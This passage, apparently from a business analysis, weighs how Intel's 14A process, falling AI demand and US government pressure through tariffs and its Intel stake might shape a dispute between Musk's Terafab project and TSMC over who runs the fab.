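A working Intel process would help Musk most. He would need evidence from large chips, since small ones can yield fairly well even on a poor process. An outside customer receiving good 14A processors in volume would be much more convincing than a test chip or another announcement from Intel. If that happened in 2028 or 2029, Musk could offer Intel the site and the orders, and TSMC would have to consider relaxing its condition to avoid losing them. Until then, Musk gains more from having Intel as a possible supplier than he would from using it.

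A fall in AI demand would also strengthen Musk's position as a buyer, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have spare capacity and might compete for his orders. But it would make Terafab harder to justify, because TSMC would not need another company's fab and Musk could buy chips for less than it would cost to make them. SpaceX might also struggle to keep investing six times its AI revenue if investors lost confidence. Both sides could then refuse a deal without losing much, and the dispute over who runs the fab might lapse.

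Pressure from the US government is harder to predict. Lu asked in October, without offering evidence, whether President Trump had pushed TSMC towards Terafab. The government could use its chip tariffs to apply pressure, since the trade terms that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026 link tariff relief to building fabs in America. TSMC can meet that requirement by building in Arizona and Brazos County, without helping Musk.

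The US government has also owned about 10% of Intel since August 2025, so it would gain if Musk chose Intel's 14A process. It might press him to give Intel the work instead of pressing TSMC to accept his terms. Even if the government wanted TSMC at Terafab, it would have little reason to care who ran the production line, as long as the fab was in Texas and made good chips. It would be more likely to push for a quick agreement, which could mean pressing Musk to give way, since his companies have never run a fab.
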